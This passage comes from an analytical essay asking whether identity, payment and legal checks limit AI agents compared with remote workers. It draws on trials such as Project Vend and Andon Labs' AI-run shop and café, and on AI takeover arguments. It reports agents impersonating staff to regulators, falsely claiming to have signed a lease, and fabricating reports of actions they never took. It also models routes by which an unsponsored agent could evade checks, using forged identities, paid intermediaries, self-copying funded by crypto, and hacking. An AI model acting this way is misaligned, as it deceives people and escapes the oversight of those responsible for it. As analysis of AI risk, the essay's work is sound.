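Claudius still made bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, it offered that person a security guard job at $10 an hour. It had no authority to offer the job, and the pay was below California's minimum wage. It also believed a false report about a vote and announced that an employee had become the company's chief executive.

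These were all failures of judgement. Claudius had few chances to fail a check, because its customers mostly worked in the same building and it could not pay suppliers itself. Anthropic withheld payment access so that the agent would always go to a human before buying anything. Andon Labs supplied the hardware and stocked the shelves.

### A shop and a café with AI managers

Andon Labs then gave agents businesses that serve the public. Andon Market opened in San Francisco on 10 April 2026 with Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, as its manager. Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers and paid by credit card. It also ordered the shop's internet connection, rubbish collection and security system, as NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports.

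People had already dealt with the strictest checks. Andon Labs' staff opened Luna's bank and email accounts and still approve significant purchases. A human also signed the three-year lease, although Luna told NBC News that it had signed the lease itself. Leah Stamm, who works at Andon Labs, said that some of the documents legally required a handwritten signature and a notary, so a better model would not have helped.

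Luna advertised for staff on Indeed, interviewed about 20 people with its camera off and hired two. It decided not to tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, according to Fortune (2026), so they can hold it responsible for their wages.

Luna's worst mistakes again had little to do with checks. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with TaskRabbit's country menu. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* mentions muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders. Luna expected to profit within three months, but the founders thought that was unlikely.

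The same company opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs signed the lease, and the café's website lists a company, Vectorview AB, as the operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*. Daily Sabah reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts and obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating.

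The outdoor seating permit is the clearest case of an agent dealing with a government check. Many Swedish services require BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to people, but the police website that handles these permits didn't, so Mona could apply. If the site had required it, a human would have had to log in. The police returned Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but a later one succeeded.

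Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. It may have expected officials to take an email from a person more seriously, or this may have been one of its many lapses of judgement, which included buying 6,000 napkins, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. By early May the café had taken in more than $5,700, but less than $5,000 of its money was left, according to AP (2026).

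Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that trials like this waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, such as the police who had to deal with Mona's sketch and the suppliers who received emails headed "EMERGENCY". He wants operators to review anything an agent sends to outsiders. AI Digest already does this for an agent's first contact with a stranger, but the review slows the agents and makes the trials less informative about what an agent would do alone.

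### Which obstacles faded

The table compares the main trials. Published accounts don't record every time a person stepped in, so the last column lists only the reported help with checks.

| Trial | Models | Length | Result | Help from people with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village fundraiser, April 2025 | Seven, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 38 days | $1,984 | AI Digest supplied Google accounts |
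| Village event, May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | 33 days | 23 guests | Viewers coached agents through CAPTCHAs; staff ended the search for a venue |
| Village stores, June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About three weeks | $255 profit | Staff member lent his details; viewers solved CAPTCHAs for two agents |
| Project Vend, first phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A month | Lost money | Humans handled purchases |
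| Project Vend, second phase, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5 | Several months | Few loss-making weeks by the end | Humans handled purchases |
| Andon Market, April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Open-ended | Founders doubted an early profit | Staff signed the lease, opened the bank account and approved large purchases |
| Andon Café, April 2026 | Gemini | Open-ended | Over $5,700 in sales by early May | Andon Labs signed the lease |
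| Village fundraiser, spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and others | Similar hours to 2025 | $510 | A supporter verified one account; staff approved outreach |
| Village event, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 | Six days | 15 guests | Organiser found the venue and signed for it |

Agents' trouble with buttons and menus faded quickly. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that, unlike o3, GPT-5.2 had not invented a phone or a budget. CAPTCHAs have probably become less of an obstacle too. The Village's 2026 accounts don't show its newer agents solving them, but GPT-5.6 Sol passed four in AISI's July 2026 incident.

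Signatures, bank accounts and identity checks remained barriers even as agents improved. Luna is far more capable than the agents that got stuck on Printful in 2025, but it still needed a person for the lease and the bank account. Once people had provided those, it could do most of the remaining paperwork itself, which the earlier agents probably couldn't have done.

Attracting an audience was no easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, while GPT-5.4 barely reached ten in 2026.

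These comparisons are rough because each trial happened once and the help, tools and goals changed along with the models. The Village also runs only one copy of each model, with a memory that lasts for months. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded so many supposed website errors in its memory that it came to expect more, and a fresh copy might have done better.

Every agent in the table also had a sponsor that wanted it to follow the rules. AI Digest restricts whom its agents contact, and Anthropic kept Claudius from handling payments. An agent whose operator didn't care about the rules might get past more checks, but it would also have no sponsor to sign a lease for it.

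### Agents' own accounts

The evidence on agents with less help is mostly first-hand accounts, such as those from Kristy AI, Field Notes Studio and EmaadS, whose agents tried to earn money and stopped at registration forms or identity checks. The Village gives some reason to be careful with such accounts, because AI Digest could compare what its agents wrote with what had happened.

Gemini's post about the T-shirt contest attributes almost everything that went wrong to broken software, but its editors added notes explaining that most of the "bugs" were Gemini's own misclicks. o3 believed it had sold nothing, but AI Digest's final count showed eight orders. Tekofsky also describes a review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent decided to make something up and did so, for example by reporting an action it had never taken.

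An agent's report that a site rejected it is more believable when the agent cites a rule that others can look up, such as Superteam Earn's ban on entries from agents. If an agent reports only that a form didn't work, it may have filled the form in badly. Agents can also give up because they wrongly assume that a check will block them. During the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel until a supporter told it that it could. It then opened one and published the campaign's video there.

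## Whether the checks make an AI less capable than a remote worker

GPT-5.4 wrongly assumed that it couldn't open a YouTube channel. Writers on AI risk, by contrast, often assume that a human-level AI could access anything a remote worker can.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a well-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He asks readers to imagine a huge, growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who want to bring down civilisation on Earth but can act only through the internet. He thinks people should worry about a large population of AI systems without bodies for the same reason they would find this alarming.

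Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argue in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* that an AI with direct internet access can do anything a remote worker or a hacker could do from a computer. They add that it could get help in the physical world by paying, blackmailing, tricking or simply asking people.

The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

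1. A remote worker affects the world only by exchanging messages, files and calls through a computer and a phone.
2. A human-level AI can produce any message, file or call that a remote worker can.
3. People and computer systems respond to these in the same way, whoever sent them.
4. A human-level AI can therefore have any effect on the world that a remote worker can.

Step 3 usually goes unstated. Karnofsky first describes his imagined AI as able to do roughly the same intellectual tasks as a human, then restates this as being able to do anything a remote worker could. The second description assumes that banks, websites and clients will accept the AI.

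Step 3 is often true. A client, for example, can use a finished logo no matter who drew it. But a bank compares an applicant's details with records that other organisations hold, and a court asks who made a promise before enforcing it. Step 2 has exceptions too. A more intelligent AI could write a better cover letter, but it couldn't forge the digital signature in a passport chip.

The comparison with another planet avoids some of these problems, because the people there wouldn't have passports or bank accounts on Earth either. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them. Authorities would struggle to detect the danger because the property would officially belong to humans. His argument can therefore hold without step 3, but only if the AI systems find reliable human intermediaries or take over computers without permission.

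Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Like an AI, a prisoner has to work through other people, but a crime boss usually enters prison with loyal associates and a reputation for punishing traitors, and a new agent has neither.

They also point out that many users demanded GPT-4o back after OpenAI withdrew it, even though the model hadn't tried to recruit supporters. This shows that an AI can win people's loyalty. But users risk very little by complaining to OpenAI, whereas someone who lends an AI a bank account could lose his savings or his freedom.

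### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a capable AI will inevitably become powerful, meaning able to modify its environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but argue that people can stop capable systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.

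People who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, tend to doubt that identity and payment checks will make an AI less capable than a remote worker. They concentrate on giving AI systems good goals. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to limit what the systems can do, for example by auditing them and giving each one access only to what its task requires. They also count existing financial controls as protection.

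Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits on an AI's power are external, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a person had to sign the lease for Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that participants in some experiments on AI persuasion had nothing to lose, while those in others had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus. If they are right, an agent would struggle to talk a stranger into lending his passport for free, but it could pay him. The Americans who hosted laptops for North Korean workers got a share of the money, so they didn't have to be persuaded to act against what they saw as their own interests.

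Part of the case for AI as a normal technology is that organisations adopt new tools slowly. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for that adoption. For deliberate misuse, they rely instead on society strengthening its defences.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that external controls are valuable while AI is close to human level but would fail against much more capable systems. It compares them to ordinary computer security, which stops common criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. It also argues that there is no reason to expect persuasion to stop improving at the human level, just as someone who knew only the people in one village might not have predicted how charismatic Ronald Reagan could be.

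*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) confirms that researchers still disagree about whether safety measures can ever be enough for highly capable systems. They disagree less about an AI that only matches a remote worker, since both sides expect controls to be useful.

AI Futures Project also argues that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads, which applies even to human-level AI. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Much of this use bypassed their institutions. Similarly, an agent doesn't need every bank to trust it if one careless person will act as its principal.

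Checks can also improve, as when a bank replaces photos of passports with electronic identification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the balance as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t and C_control is society's ability to monitor and restrain them. The bank's change increases C_control, but the formula can't predict anything because nobody can currently measure either quantity.

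### A skilled human without papers

A remote worker has both a human mind and legal papers, so comparing one with an AI agent mixes two differences. A fairer test of step 3 changes only the papers, by comparing the first designer with a second who has the same skills but no birth registration or identity document.

Her situation is common. The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* (2025) estimates that more than 800 million people, or about one in ten, have no official proof of identity. More than half of them are children whose births nobody registered. In many developing countries, about 41% of adults without identification say they can't buy a SIM card. Some also can't get a formal job or open a bank account.

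The second designer can't prove her identity to Upwork, however talented she is, and she may not have a phone number to receive its code. Two people with equal ability can therefore have very different access, so Step 3 fails even for humans.

Even so, people without identity documents or bank accounts find ways to work and pay. According to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025), 1.3 billion adults have no financial account, though about 900 million of them have a mobile phone. At most about 400 million adults lack official identification, so most adults without accounts must lack them for other reasons, such as cost or distance from a bank.

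Only half of wage earners in developing countries receive their pay into an account, and many of the others are probably paid in cash. Some Nigerians without an account use a family member's, according to Economic Confidential.

The second designer could paint a shop sign for cash or ask her brother to receive a foreign client's payment. Some of her neighbours would trust her without seeing a document because they know her. She is still a legal person and can apply for papers, although she may find it hard to prove who she is in court.

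An AI agent can't take cash, has no relatives to help it and can't apply for a birth certificate. It may be better than a human remote worker at forging documents, and it can contact thousands of possible helpers, but they would all be strangers.

The World Bank's surveys cover whole populations, so we can't use them to estimate how much a highly skilled person could earn without papers. The North Korean IT workers, who earned large sums under other people's names, are closer to that case. But a government organised them, so an individual would probably earn much less.

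*The Agent Economy* calls identity barriers "insurmountable" for agents with no legal status. That seems too strong, because the North Korean workers got past many of the same barriers.

### Three checks and twenty attempts

Suppose an unsponsored agent must pass a CAPTCHA, a phone check and an identity check to open a bank account, and its chances of passing them are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively (these numbers are invented). The chance that one application succeeds is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.054, or 5.4%.

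Making twenty independent applications instead of one raises the agent's chance of at least one success from 5.4% to about 67%, or 1 − (1 − 0.054)²⁰.

But the attempts may not be independent. Perhaps the agent's forged passports all have the same flaw, or all twenty applications come from a network address that the banks distrust. If a shared problem like this makes the applications all succeed or all fail, twenty attempts give the agent the same 5.4% chance as one.

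A flaw could also affect only the identity check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent's type of forgery fools every bank, and otherwise it fools none. The agent can keep retrying the CAPTCHA and the phone check, so its overall chance of success approaches but can't exceed 10%.

| Applications | Chance of at least one account |
|---|---|
| One | 5.4% |
| Twenty, all independent | 67% |
| Twenty, with a type of forgery that fools every bank or none | 10% |
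| Twenty that all succeed or all fail | 5.4% |

A more intelligent agent might work out what was wrong and change its method, even if the banks didn't explain the rejection.

Now suppose the agent pays a man to open the account in his own name. He passes every check, so the agent gets access on the first attempt. But each month there is a 5% chance that he steals the money, quits or reports the agent.

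The chance that the arrangement lasts a month is 95%, and the chance that it lasts a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%. If a business depends on five such people, each with a different role, the chance that all five stay for a year is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%.

If the agent hires a spare for each role and doesn't replace anyone who leaves, the chance that every role is still filled after a year is about 31%. Replacing people would raise that chance, but hiring spares doubles the number of people who could report the agent.

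### Copies, speed and fear of prison

Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more.

Copying an AI agent doesn't give each copy its own identity documents. If a hundred million copies each needed their own bank account, they would need a hundred million forged or borrowed identities. They could share one account, but freezing that account would stop them all.

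Several hundred million copies would also need enormous data centres. A developer that has already trained a leading model has access to those, but an unsponsored agent would have to rent or steal the computing power. The agents with the most copies will therefore probably have principals, at least at first.

Karnofsky expects this too. He thinks people will create huge numbers of AI systems because it is profitable and put them to work throughout the economy. Their owners will already have passed the checks. If the systems turned against their owners, a bank's identity check wouldn't detect this, because the account would still belong to a real customer. He suggests AI systems might appear to be working for a company while secretly using its servers for their own plans.

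*Agent-to-Agent Finance* warns that "capability is not authority", so a company should know what its agent can do and also limit what it is allowed to do. Spending caps and monitoring would protect better against a disloyal agent than checking the owner's passport again.

Speed helps an agent send applications and look for lax services. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly objects that Narayanan and Kapoor only touch on this kind of risk, which comes from acting at far greater volume than before. But speed can't shorten every check, since a ten-year credit history takes ten years to build even for an agent that works a hundred times as fast as the designer.

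Prison also doesn't deter an agent, but its human helpers do fear it, and Christina Chapman's long sentence may discourage people from running laptop farms. Allen and colleagues point out that even an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet isn't free from human control, because a person can switch off the computers it runs on.

### What an agent with a principal can do

For a small job, the checks hardly make an agent with a principal less capable than a remote worker. The designer's agent may occasionally have to wait for her to complete a face check or approve a purchase, and some sites will block it, but it can work all night and much faster than she can.

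*SoK* (2026), a survey of security for agents that buy and sell, proposes that whoever deploys an agent should pass an identity check when they deploy it. The agent would count as an automated process, not a customer. If banks adopted this approach, one check of a human could cover everything the agent does within its limits.

For a large, lasting business, the principal has to do more, as Andon Labs did for Luna. But a human who manages a shop for an employer also needs authority to sign a lease or open an account in the company's name, so comparing Luna with an independent business owner exaggerates the effect of being an AI.

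However, an agent depends more on its principal than a human employee does on an employer. A human designer could leave her employer, take her savings and use her reputation to find other work. If an agent's principal withdraws support, the agent may lose its accounts, its reviews and the computer it runs on.

Waiting for the principal's approval can also slow an agent down. If fifty copies each ask for one approval an hour and each approval takes her two minutes, she has 100 minutes of work every hour. She must either run fewer copies or let them do more without asking. Letting them do more without asking means they achieve more, but she has less chance to catch mistakes or disloyalty.

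### What an agent without a principal can do

An unsponsored agent can do small jobs if both its customers and its suppliers accept cryptocurrency. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how such an agent might sustain itself by selling its work, spending the income on servers and access to an AI model, and saving the rest. Once it had saved enough, it could rent another server and start a copy, so that shutting down one copy wouldn't end the operation.

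Suppose an agent earns $300 a month, spends $200 and needs $200 to start a copy. It could start one every two months. If every copy did equally well, there would be 64 agents after a year, earning $19,200 a month between them.

The copies would struggle to find that much work at present. TRM Labs estimates that all agents together spend less than that each month through x402, although people and ordinary programs could also be customers. The copies would also compete with one another and probably depend on the same few suppliers and the same stablecoin.

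For jobs like these, an unsponsored agent might earn as much as a human without papers, or more, because it can do many jobs at once. It would still be less capable than a remote worker with papers, who can also serve the much larger number of clients who pay in ordinary money.

The gap between an AI agent and a remote worker is much wider for a large, lasting enterprise. A more intelligent agent would be better at choosing helpers and noticing early signs of betrayal, but it still couldn't take a helper to court or offer a client someone to sue.

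Crime is a partial exception. A thief doesn't have to prove their identity to the victim, and the North Korean hackers who robbed the exchange ByBit didn't have to be approved customers. An agent with similar hacking skills could perhaps become rich without passing any identity checks, and then pay many people to act for it. But it would still need those people to keep working for it, and some of them might report it to the police for a reward instead.
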